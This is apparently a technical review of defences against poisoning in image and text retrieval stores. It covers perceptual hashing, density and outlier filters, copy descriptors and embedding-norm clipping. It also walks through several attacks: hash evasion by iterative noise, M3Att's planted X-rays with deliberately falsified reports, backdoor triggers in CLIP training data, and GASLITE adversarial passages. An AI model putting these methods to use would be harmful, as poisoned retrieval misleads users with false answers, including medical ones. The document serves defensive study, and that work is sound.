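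McKeown and Buchanan judged two algorithms, ColourHash and Wavehash, unsuitable for large collections. ColourHash, which compares the colours in an image, assigned only three different hashes to more than 60,000 of the million photographs. Wavehash gave 5,527 photographs the same hash.

Product photographs on white backgrounds, or scanned pages, probably resemble one another more than Flickr or ImageNet pictures do. An operator with such a store should run the hash on the store itself and look at a sample of the matches before choosing a threshold. A few thousand random pairs would be too few to detect a rate of one in 100 million.

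### What to do with a group of copies

Once a filter has found a group of copies, the operator can keep one, delete them all or ask a person to look. Liu and colleagues kept one, as is usual when the aim is to save space. Their own test shows that this is a weak defense against poisoning, since one false entry can be enough for an attack to succeed.

Which copy the filter keeps also matters. Suppose a store holds a press photograph of the White House with a correct description, and an attacker adds five copies with false descriptions. A filter that keeps one of the six at random will keep a false description five times out of six. Keeping the oldest entry would preserve the correct description here, but would favour the attacker whenever a false entry arrived first.

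Deleting the whole group would have removed every planted pair in the dirty-label test. It would also remove any genuine entry with the same picture, so an attacker could get an original deleted by uploading copies of it.

If the filter uses a perceptual hash, an attacker might not even need a copy of a genuine image to get it removed. Jain and colleagues report that Dolhansky and Ferrer altered an image until its hash matched that of a chosen target. Such a collision would let an attacker get a genuine image removed along with an unrelated upload. Struppek and colleagues, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), suggest adding a second hash on the server, where the attacker cannot examine it.

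Collisions are hard to produce without access to the hash's internals. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tried to bring an image's hash within 10% of a target's bits using at most 5,000 queries. They failed every time with PDQ, NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

Human review avoids both kinds of mistake, but checking 5,000 chance pairs would take a reviewer days. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one copy automatically when both the images and the texts are identical. If the texts differ, the operator could hold back the newer entries until someone has compared them. The operator should also exclude these entries from retrieval, since a false entry can do damage while it awaits review.

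### Image spam as an early case

In the 2000s, spammers sent advertisements as images designed to defeat text-reading software, and they randomly altered each copy so that no two files were the same. Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007), in *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, noticed that images sent in the same batch still looked alike. Conventional spam filters caught some of each batch, and near-duplicate detection then found the others. Their prototype had a high detection rate and wrongly flagged fewer than one legitimate image in 100,000.

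Virus Bulletin (2006) described a filter that compared colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a picture contains. The filter was fast and had a good detection rate, but it produced many false positives. A comparison loose enough to match pictures despite the noise spammers added could also match pictures that were different.

The approach of Wang and colleagues carries over to a vector store. Once a reviewer confirms that an image is poisoned, the operator can search the store for its near-duplicates and add its hash to a list of banned images. Because the search starts from a known bad image, it need not examine every innocent pair in the store. However, spammers in 2007 only randomised their pictures, whereas an attacker can now compute changes aimed at a particular hash.

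### Small changes that move the hash

Jain and colleagues studied an attacker who has a banned image and wants to get it past a scanner that stores its hash. The attacker can compute the hash of any image but doesn't need to know how the algorithm works.

The attacker shrinks the image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and adds many small random patterns to it. The attacker records how each pattern changes the hash distance and uses the results to estimate which direction of change increases the distance fastest. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction and repeats, allowing a little more noise whenever progress stops. Finally, the attacker scales the change up and applies it to the full-size colour image. Each step computes 800 hashes, and most images need a few hundred steps.

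Jain and colleagues ran this attack 10,000 times against each of five hashes, including PDQ and two forms of pHash. It failed only once, against aHash, a simple hash based on average brightness. For PDQ they used thresholds of 70, 85 and 90, far looser than the recommended 30. Even at 90, the attack could get 73% of images past the filter with a typical change of at most 0.10 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 of the 255 colour steps. They describe changes of this size as imperceptible.

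The mathematics of the DCT explains why so little noise is needed. Take the version of pHash that keeps the 64 coefficients as numbers instead of reducing them to bits, and measure its distances as ordinary straight-line lengths. Write A for the step from the small grey image to the 64 coefficients, and δ for the attacker's change to that image. The transform preserves lengths and pHash then discards most of the coefficients, so

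‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

To move the hash by T, the attacker must therefore change the small image by at least T. A change of exactly T is enough if it consists only of wave patterns that pHash keeps. The largest threshold tested for this version was 1.6, which spread over 32 × 32 pixels is only 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 colour steps.

Loosening the threshold is a weak defence because it soon flags most of the harmless images too. The operator could also add the hashes of altered copies to the banned list. To test this, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 images, starting from different random noise. The distances between versions of the same image were about as large as the threshold, so adding one version to the list would do little to help detect the others.

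That result also matters for a filter that looks for groups of matching images inside a store. An attacker who plants five copies has to keep all ten pairs from matching, and some pairs would still match if the distances were close to the threshold. The attacker could probably solve this by aiming for a larger distance from the original, but the noise would be more visible.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, reports that Hao and colleagues could greatly change an image's hash while barely changing how the image looked, even when the scanner ran on a server that accepted only a limited number of queries. Struppek and colleagues found that an attacker with access to NeuralHash's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, can evade it by changing an image only slightly. They also called NeuralHash "in no way robust" against evasion without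 gradients.

This last finding seems to contradict McKeown and Buchanan, who found NeuralHash the least affected by ordinary edits. The results may differ because they define a match differently. After a 5% crop, only about 1% of images kept the same NeuralHash, but on average just 6 of the 96 bits had changed. A filter that requires identical hashes would miss nearly all of these copies, while one that allows up to 10 differing bits would find most.

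Madden and colleagues argue that the earlier studies exaggerate the danger by allowing attackers almost unlimited queries. They allowed at most 5,000 queries per image and a typical change below 0.1 per pixel, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. On 100 ImageNet images, their best attack succeeded 1% of the time against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA result fits poorly with their conclusion that all three hashes are notably robust.

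Madden and colleagues' result for PDQ also depends on limits that may not apply to a vector store. PDQ is open source, so an attacker can run it on their own computer as often as necessary. The paper cites an earlier attack that used up to eight million queries and had a 73% success rate against PDQ. Also, 30% of PDQ's bits is 77, so an attacker facing a filter with a threshold of 30 bits needs to change far fewer. The query limit would matter if the operator used a private hash and told uploaders nothing about the distances.

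Madden and colleagues also proposed flipping a random tenth of the bits in each hash, which makes the direction of change harder to estimate. This cut the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. In a filter that compares stored PDQ hashes with one another, however, both hashes in a pair would carry random flips, so two perfect copies would differ in about 46 bits on average, and a threshold of 30 would miss them. An operator who never reveals hashes to uploaders has little need for this defense.

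### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced more general attacks and the first serious defences. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined changes at several resolutions into a single attack on perceptual hashing. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how robust eight neural-network hashes are with and without extra protection. The eight included NeuralHash but not ordinary PDQ.

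Without protection, an attacker with full knowledge of the system evaded these hashes 98.6% of the time on average. An attacker without access to the model's internals succeeded 20.6% of the time on average, with rates from zero to 73% depending on the hash. A defence called DualShield reduced these averages to 11.8% and 1.3%, respectively. With DualShield, an image's owner adds a faint pattern before putting it online, which makes later copies easier to recognise. When someone uploads an image, the system repeatedly adds random noise to both the upload and the owner's image, then takes a majority vote on whether they match.

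Only the vote is of much use against poisoned images. The attacker supplies the images and will not add a pattern that makes them easier to catch. Sun and colleagues also tested the vote alone, and the figures were much weaker:

| Protection | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion without access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Majority vote | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Majority vote and added pattern | 11.8% | 1.3% |

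An operator could still add the pattern to the store's own genuine images before publishing them, which would help detect altered copies. With some hashes, however, the protection lets more ordinary edits escape detection. For SSCD, a model trained to detect copied images, the full protection raised the share that escaped from 0.5% to 23.6%, mostly because of cropping and rotation. The majority vote also multiplies the computation for every comparison, so it suits a second check on a few suspicious pairs better than a scan of the whole store.

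Two of the eight hashes come from CertPHash, a 2025 method that trains hashes with a mathematical guarantee against small image changes. Attacks without access to the model never evaded either one. But in the configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, one matched every pair of unrelated images and the other matched about 6% of such pairs. A hash that matches everything can't be evaded but is useless as a filter, so evasion rates mean little without false match rates.

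It is unclear how much a second hash would add. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that a change that evades one algorithm will probably evade many others, but McKeown and Buchanan cite results by Dolhansky and Ferrer in which attacks did not transfer well between classical and neural hashes. If that holds, an attacker would have to defeat a classical hash such as PDQ and a neural one separately. Running both would at least catch more ordinary edits, since NeuralHash changes little under the crops and borders that defeat PDQ.

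### Images that were never copies

All of these attacks start from an existing picture and try to hide the connection. An attacker with an image generator can instead make a new picture each time, which leaves no copy for even a more robust hash to find. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* points out that a perceptual hash compares images, not the things they depict, so two very different pictures of the same object will not match.

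In the clean-label attack, the image generator makes a separate picture for each paraphrase of the false description. Five images of Buckingham Palace made from differently worded prompts will usually differ in viewpoint, light and layout, so their hashes should be about as far apart as those of other pictures of palaces, even before the attacker adds any noise. A perceptual hash would therefore probably do no better here than SHA-256 did, although this would need to be tested.

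Avoiding hashes in this way takes little computing time. Liu and colleagues needed less than a minute on one graphics processor to adjust each generated image, so all 250 images for their 50 queries would take about four hours at most. A less careful attacker might generate one picture and plant five versions of it with different noise. A perceptual hash would probably catch these, because noise aimed at the retriever's encoder may not change the hash much.

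Edited photographs such as the rooster in Vis-Poison fall in between. Only the foot is different, which barely changes a hash built from broad areas of light and dark. If the store holds the original photograph, a perceptual hash would probably match the two, and a reviewer who saw them side by side could spot the extra toe. If the original is not in the store, there is no hash to match the edited photograph against.

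## Finding clumps and isolated images by embedding density

A density filter measures how much empty space surrounds each embedding to find clumps and isolated images. If an attacker wants one query to retrieve five generated pictures of Buckingham Palace, their embeddings may have to lie close together, even if the pictures have nothing in common pixel by pixel. An image that the attacker has pushed towards the text queries may instead lie far from every other image.

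### Measuring the space around an image

The usual measurement is the k-th neighbour distance, written k-dist(x), which is the distance from an embedding x to its k-th nearest neighbour. For embeddings of length 1, distance follows directly from cosine similarity:

distance(u, v) = √(2 − 2 cos(u, v))

A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to a distance of 0.24, and a cosine of 0.8 to a distance of 0.63. A very small k-dist means that at least k other images are close to x. A very large k-dist means that x is isolated or belongs to a small, remote group. Measuring k-dist takes little compute because vector stores are already designed to find nearest neighbours.

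A single threshold works badly when some subjects are naturally more crowded than others. In a store with thousands of passport photographs and a few dozen holiday pictures, the passport photographs would look like a clump and the holiday pictures would look isolated. The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing each image with its own neighbours. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use a simplified version:

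LOF(x) = (1/k) · Σ k-dist(x) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of x

A score near 1 means x has about as much space around it as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means it has more. The original LOF replaces k-dist with the average distance to all k neighbours, and never counts a neighbour as closer than that neighbour's own k-dist. This makes the score fluctuate less.

Suppose nine images have embeddings along a line. Five genuine images are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an isolated one is at 9, and an attacker has planted three at 20, 20.1 and 20.2.

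| Image | k-dist, k = 2 | LOF, k = 2 | k-dist, k = 3 | LOF, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, at 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Isolated, at 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Planted, at 20.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 1.2 |

With k = 2, the planted image's k-dist is a tenth of the genuine image's. With k = 3, its third neighbour is the image at 9, and its k-dist jumps from the smallest in the table to the largest. The same group therefore looks too crowded or too isolated depending on k, and LOF misses it in both cases. At k = 3, two of the planted image's three neighbours are as remote as it is, so its LOF score is near 1.

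An operator who expects groups of about five should measure k-dist at k = 4 or less to find clumps. Finding remote groups with LOF requires a k several times the group size, so that most of the neighbours lie outside the group.

### Removing near-copies by their embeddings

The best-known software for finding clumps in image collections comes from people who wanted smaller training sets, not from people looking for attackers. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, proceed as follows:

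1. Compute a CLIP embedding for every image.
2. Sort the embeddings into 50,000 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Compute the cosine of every pair within a cluster and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

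Clustering makes the search practical by reducing the number of comparisons. For 440 million images, the number falls from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to about 4.6 × 10¹². However, the method never compares two duplicates that fall into different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues ran it on LAION-440M, a set of image-text pairs from the web, and their results suggest that a clump is weak evidence of an attack. At a cosine threshold of 0.99905, 30% of the images had at least one duplicate, and at 0.97, half did. Many were product pictures that several shops had used with slightly different margins or crops. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

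These thresholds are also too strict to find images that target the same query but are not near-duplicates. In the clean-label attack of Liu and colleagues, planted image-text pairs with a cosine of 0.95 to the query can have a cosine as low as about 0.8 with one another. A threshold near 0.8 would delete about 70% of LAION-440M. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues embed image and text together, while Abbas and colleagues embed only the image, but it suggests how many harmless images a looser threshold can catch.

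Deduplication also requires a rule for which copy to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar procedure that removed about 30% of a set of training videos and kept the version with the highest resolution. This rule is sensible for training data, but in a vector store an attacker could make sure the poisoned image is kept by increasing its resolution.

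A general-purpose encoder such as CLIP places different pictures of the same subject near one another, which is a nuisance when the aim is to find copies. A copy-detection descriptor is an embedding trained to keep such pictures apart. SSCD, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, introduced, learns to give an image and its edited versions similar embeddings. Its training also minimises

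L = −(1/N) · Σ log(distance from image i to the nearest image that is not its copy)

over each batch of N images. This quantity is large when unrelated images are very close, so training pushes them apart and spreads the embeddings evenly. One threshold can then serve the whole collection.

Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are edited copies. They measured average precision using one threshold for all queries. SSCD scored 61.5%, against 13.1% for SimCLR, the general training method it builds on. They then adjusted each similarity by subtracting the query image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a background collection. A query image from a crowded region therefore needed a closer match to count as a copy, much as with LOF, and average precision rose to 72.5%.

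Descriptors continue to improve. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2025) reports 72.6% for a descriptor and 88.7% for a model that compares two images directly. In *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022) found that the hardest copies to detect were severe crops and images pasted onto unrelated pictures, when the editor had also altered some of the pixels. Pizzi and colleagues report that SSCD can mistake different photographs of one landmark for copies and is imprecise on images made up entirely of text. The weakness on text matters for stores of scanned pages.

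An operator who wants to find both edited copies of one photograph and different pictures drawn together by pixel noise needs a density filter on the retriever's own embeddings as well as a copy descriptor. Edited copies should be close together in both CLIP and SSCD, but there is no particular reason to expect noise that draws different pictures together in CLIP to do the same in SSCD.

### When planted images have to clump

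How close planted images must be to one another depends on how close each is to the query and on how many there are. Suppose an attacker plants m images whose embeddings v₁, …, vₘ have length 1, and each has a cosine of at least s with the query q. Each embedding extends at least s in the direction of q, so their sum extends at least ms in that direction and must be at least that long:

‖v₁ + … + vₘ‖² ≥ m²s²

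Multiplying out the left side gives m, from each embedding with itself, plus the cosines of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Rearranging gives

average cosine between planted images ≥ (ms² − 1) / (m − 1)

For two images, this reduces to the earlier limit of 2s² − 1.

| Cosine with the query (s) | Two images, minimum cosine | Five images, minimum average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
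| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | −0.68 | −0.05 |

The limit is tighter for larger groups because two images can sit on opposite sides of the query, but five cannot all be opposite one another. At s = 0.9, the planted images must lie fairly close together. At s = 0.4, the limit is negative and doesn't require them to be close. Typed queries usually fall in the lower part of this table because CLIP's cosines between texts and images are low. Similarities can be much higher when users search with a picture.

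The same inequality also holds for genuine images. If the ten best photographs of the White House all have a cosine of 0.9 with a user's snapshot, they must lie close together. A clump is therefore informative only if the planted images are closer to the query than the genuine ones. They are closer in the dirty-label attack, where the planted image is the user's own picture. But an attacker who alters images can stop as soon as they outrank the genuine results, and the planted group will then be hardly denser than the images around it.

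The inequality also doesn't apply if the attacker plants only one image. According to *DSPrompt* (2026), the attacker in PoisonedEye moves that image towards the centre of a class. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes hubs that are also single images, each designed to have an embedding close to the average embedding of a sample of queries.

### Cluster filters for retrieved texts

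Text filters have had more success with clumps, mainly because the attacks they faced planted several similar texts per question. The usual precedent is *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which uses k-means to split the retrieved texts into two clusters and looks for one whose members are suspiciously similar. Before deleting that cluster, it uses the ROUGE-L score to check how many words the members share. A poisoned text and a clean one in the same cluster usually share few words, so the filter spares them both. In a second stage, the language model compares the remaining texts with its own knowledge.

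The table shows how often the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers.

| Planted texts per question | No defence | Cluster filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The cluster filter works very well against two or more planted texts but poorly against one. A single text forms no group, so Zhou and colleagues left that case to the second stage. When they varied the style and logic of the planted texts, the attack succeeded for at most 9% of questions. That test used both stages, so it is unclear how much the clustering contributed.

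*GuardRAG* (2026), a later text defence, gives better evidence that planted texts clump. It tested 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets. The planted texts were closer to one another than to the clean texts in 896 cases, and they all fell into a single cluster in 862. These attacks did not try to spread their texts out.

False positives are the main weakness. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* tested TrustRAG on three datasets and found that it wrongly flagged many clean texts. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues showed the same problem when the store held extra correct texts, because correct answers to the same question resemble one another, as poisoned texts do.

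*SeCon-RAG* (2025) moves the clustering from the retrieved texts to the whole store. It sorts all the texts with k-means and keeps a text only if

sim(text, centre of its cluster) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. The rule deletes the texts nearest each centre, on the reasoning that planted texts share a template and form tight clusters of their own. In a cluster of genuine texts, though, the ones nearest the centre are simply the most typical. An image store that used this rule could lose its plainest, most representative picture of a subject and keep the odd ones.

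Zhou and colleagues note that TrustRAG does not cover images. Its word-overlap check has no direct counterpart for pictures, although a copy descriptor might do a similar job. A more serious obstacle is that many image attacks plant only one item, and clustering failed for text in that case. Retrieving genuine images alongside the planted one doesn't weaken the attack much either. In 180 cases where their altered image ranked first, Liang and colleagues gave the model the top three images instead of only the first, and the attack's success fell from 70.6% to 63.1%.

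### A test on medical images

Few studies test density filters on image stores. DSPrompt describes retrieval-side defences for multimodal RAG as extremely limited and notes that most of them check whether an image matches its text. The most useful test is in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's attack, M3Att, targets systems that receive a medical image, retrieve similar images with their reports, and use these to answer a question or write a new report.

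The attacker doesn't know what images doctors will submit, but has a sample of the store, which Yang and colleagues argue an attacker could collect by querying the system. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form compact clusters, and future queries will probably fall into the same clusters. The attack makes use of this:

1. Sort the sample's image embeddings into 40 clusters with k-means.
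2. For each cluster, average the embeddings of the 50 images nearest the centre. This average is the target.
3. From a separate pool, take a few images whose embeddings are already similar to the target. Adjust each one briefly and keep the most promising.
4. Alter its pixels in up to 500 small steps, each of which raises its cosine with the target. No pixel value may change by more than 16/255 in total.
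5. Have GPT-5 rewrite the accompanying report so that it is wrong but plausible, for example by changing "massive" to "moderate".

The attacker planted one image per cluster, 40 in all. These always made up less than 1% of the store, so it held more than 4,000 entries, or over 100 per cluster on average. An attacker who can't see inside the encoder can estimate the right pixel changes from its outputs, which took about 4.4 minutes per image.

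Yang and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples. It lowered the average score by 8.78% across all their tasks and answering models. They also tested it against seven filters on IU-XRay, one of the X-ray collections, using a CLIP retriever. The figures are the share of queries that returned at least one planted image among the top results.

| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
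|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Remove very dense and very sparse image clusters | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Remove very dense and very sparse text clusters | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Remove images that do not match their text | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Remove texts with high perplexity | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Remove outliers among the retrieved items | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
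| Remove unusually high similarity scores | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Remove low similarity scores | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

Removing dense and sparse image clusters lowered the attack's success by at most three percentage points. The outlier test, which compared the retrieved items with one another, did no better. At top 3, the planted images appeared slightly more often with this test than without it, probably because it removed some genuine images that had ranked above them. Checking whether images match their texts had the largest effect, lowering success by 18 points at top 5. Yang and colleagues describe success as largely unchanged under the three filters they applied before retrieval, which understates the effect of the image-text check.

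The cluster filter failed because the attack plants only one image per cluster, which leaves no group of planted images to find. Each image is also designed to land near the middle of its cluster, so it isn't isolated. Yang and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found the planted images inside or right beside the dense cores of their clusters. A filter that keeps or removes whole clusters can remove such an image only by also removing the hundred or so genuine images around it.

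These figures do not show how many genuine or planted images each filter removed, so a stricter setting might have done better. None of these filters computed k-dist or LOF for individual images across the store, and such a score might give a weak sign of a planted image. If the genuine images in a cluster all have the same cosine ρ with one another, an image exactly at their average would have a cosine of about √ρ with each of them. For ρ = 0.6 that is 0.77, which would put the planted image about a quarter closer to the genuine images than they are to one another. Being closer helps it outrank them and would also give it an unusually small k-dist. But real clusters are uneven, and a genuine X-ray with a near-duplicate in the store would score much the same at small k.

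SeCon-RAG's rule of deleting the items nearest a centre might work here for the same reason, but it would also delete typical X-rays. The attacker could respond by placing poisoned images short of the centre.

M3Att's results may depend on how uniform medical images are. A cluster of holiday photographs is looser than one of chest X-rays, so a single image at its centre would probably be retrieved for a smaller share of queries. Yang and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate approached 100% when planted images made up 8% of the store. At that rate, an attacker who still used 40 clusters would have to place many images near each centre. Those images should form clumps, but Yang and colleagues didn't report how the filters performed in that case.

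### Backdoored training images

The strongest results for density filters come from work on backdoor attacks, which poison an encoder's training data rather than the vector store. For example, an attacker might add a trigger, such as a small black-and-white patch, to some training images and give them captions about bananas. The trained model then treats any picture with the patch as a banana. With CLIP, poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs can be enough for this to work almost every time.

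In their main tests, Huang and colleagues poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of 2.3 million image-text pairs from CC3M, a web collection, and trained CLIP models on the full set. They then looked for the poison using each model's own embeddings, scoring every image against a random batch of 2,048 pairs with k = 16. Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

Each score was measured by its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, and by its false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of poisoned images. The tests used two image encoders, the older ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

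| Attack and encoder | AUC, k-dist | False positives, k-dist | AUC, LOF | False positives, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Patch on images with correct captions, ResNet-50 | 96.8% | 12.8% | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Patch, ViT-B/16 | 98.5% | 6.2% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Patch on images with correct captions, ViT-B/16 | 69.2% | 84.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Three triggers with different targets, ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 68.9% | 86.2% | 56.1% |

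With ResNet-50 and an ordinary patch, detection is nearly perfect. It is much worse with ViT-B/16, particularly when the attacker patches only images that already show bananas and leaves the captions alone. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time on ViT-B/16, so the missed images did less harm. The table also shows that a high AUC can come with many false positives. Where its AUC is 96.4%, LOF would flag more than a fifth of the clean images to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

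The poisoned images share a trigger, so their embeddings form a tight group, but the filter finds them because they look isolated within their batch. Sampling causes this here, as k did in the nine-image example. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away.

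When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10%, each batch held about 200 poisoned images that served as one another's neighbours, and the AUC of LOF fell to 63%. With k = 256, more than the number of poisoned images in a typical batch, the AUC rose again, to 99.99%.

An operator can use the same method on a vector store. Measuring k-dist over the whole store reveals clumps, while measuring it in random batches makes the members of a small, remote group look isolated. If an attacker plants five images in a store of 481,782, a random batch of 2,048 that includes one of them has less than a 2% chance of including another.

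To test the filter as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that scored highest on a variant of LOF that allows for the local dimension of the data. They then retrained the ResNet-50 model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and the success rate of an attack triggered by a colour filter fell from 79% to 10%. The retrained models were about as accurate as before, partly because many of the highest-scoring images were junk, such as placeholders for pictures no longer available. Removing 10% of the images in a vector store would do more harm, because some of them would be the only correct answer to a user's query.

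A picture of a birthday cake that appeared 798 times with the same caption was also among the highest-scoring images. Nobody seems to have planted it, but it behaved like a backdoor. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from it that made their model link other images to the cake's caption 92% of the time. Reviewers of density alerts should expect to find duplicates that nobody planted but that still affect the model.

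### Why backdoored images stand out and retrieved ones need not

A backdoored image stands out because the encoder trained on it. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The patch predicts the banana caption more reliably than anything else in the picture, so the encoder learns to place all patched images in one region, whatever else they show. The attacker chooses the patch but doesn't directly control where that region lies or how far it is from the clean images.

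Images planted in a vector store don't affect the encoder, because it has already been trained. Their pixels determine their embeddings, so an attacker who can query the encoder can adjust the pixels until the embedding reaches a chosen place. In M3Att, that place is the middle of a dense cluster of genuine images. The image of a rooster with the wrong number of toes needs no adjustment, because its embedding is already among those of other roosters.

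This difference also limits what one of Huang and colleagues' robustness tests can show about vector stores. They gave the attacker control of training and added a penalty for high LOF scores on the poisoned images. Detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 99.86% to 100%. They explain that the attacker can lower the score only in particular neighbourhoods, while the filter draws new neighbourhoods at random. An attacker who moves an image into a crowded region of a store avoids this problem, because almost any batch will contain some of the image's genuine neighbours.

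Isolation should be a better clue against an image designed to be retrieved for many typed queries in a CLIP store, because such an image moves into the text region, where there are no genuine images near it. Huang and colleagues compared each image with both the images and the captions in its batch. With that method, an image in the text region would have captions as close neighbours and could look normal, so the filter should compare each image only with other images.

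Even then, a group of such images can go undetected when k is small. A score that ignores neighbours, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would not have this weakness. It measures how far an embedding lies from the average embedding in the store, relative to how widely the store's embeddings spread in that direction.

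## Scoring one image by vector norm, likelihood or editing traces

Hash and density filters can't detect a planted image that has no copies and ordinary neighbours. Other filters score each image individually, using the length of its embedding, an estimate of how probable the image is, or signs of editing.

### Long embeddings in dot-product search

When a store ranks by dot product, an embedding with a large norm (length) can outrank one whose direction is closer to the query's. For a query of norm 1, an embedding with norm 3 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2, while one with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. An attacker who wants one item to come up for many different queries can't align its embedding with all of them. Increasing the embedding's norm is easier and raises its score for every query with which it has a positive cosine.

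The evidence on vector norm comes from text. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised short passages to match clusters of questions from Natural Questions. They used Contriever, a text retriever that ranks by dot product. With 50 planted passages, at least one reached the top 20 results for 99.4% of new questions. The planted passages' embeddings had much larger norms than those of ordinary Wikipedia passages.

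Instead of deleting long passages, Zhong and colleagues tried shortening their embeddings. Clipping replaces each embedding v with

v · min(‖v‖, α) / ‖v‖

so that none is longer than α and the shorter ones stay as they are. The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make long embeddings even longer.

| Largest norm allowed (α) | Attack success, top 20 | Accuracy without an attack, top 20 |
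|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| All norms equal (cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping embedding norms at 1.75 nearly stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Switching to cosine similarity lowered accuracy by seven points, so the norms evidently carry some useful information in Contriever. Unlike filtering, clipping removes no items, so a genuine item with a long embedding only ranks somewhat lower.

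In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested a norm filter against an attacker who knows about it. Their attack, GASLITE, appends about 100 computed tokens to a hostile statement to move the passage's embedding towards the average embedding of sample queries on one subject, such as Harry Potter or vaccines. They planted ten passages per subject in a collection of 8.8 million and tested them with other queries on the same subject. With a version of Contriever trained on that collection, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 99.9% of queries.

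The filter removed every passage with an embedding longer than the longest clean one, so it had no false positives by design. It caught the GASLITE passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif then added a penalty on embedding length to the attack's objective. The new passages had shorter embeddings, and after filtering they still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. Success fell sharply once the norms dropped below 2, which is close to the norm of the longest clean embeddings. The filter reduced the attack's success by about nine-tenths, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better-tuned attack would lose less.

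A cut-off at the largest clean norm depends entirely on one image. If the store holds a single unusual clean image with a very long embedding, an attacker can use embeddings just as long without being flagged. A cut-off at, say, the 99.9th percentile of clean norms avoids this but flags a few clean images.

Some dot-product retrievers give an attacker little room to raise a passage's score by increasing its embedding's norm. ANCE, another text retriever, rescales its output in its last layer, so its embeddings probably differ little in norm. Compared with the hostile statement alone, GASLITE raised a passage's dot product with its target query by only 3% against ANCE, but more than sevenfold against the trained version of Contriever. The planted passage still ranked first for every targeted query on both retrievers, so a norm filter could miss a completely successful attack on ANCE. Cosine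 similarity doesn't stop the attack either. With E5, a retriever that uses it, ten planted passages reached the top ten for 70% of queries on the chosen subject.

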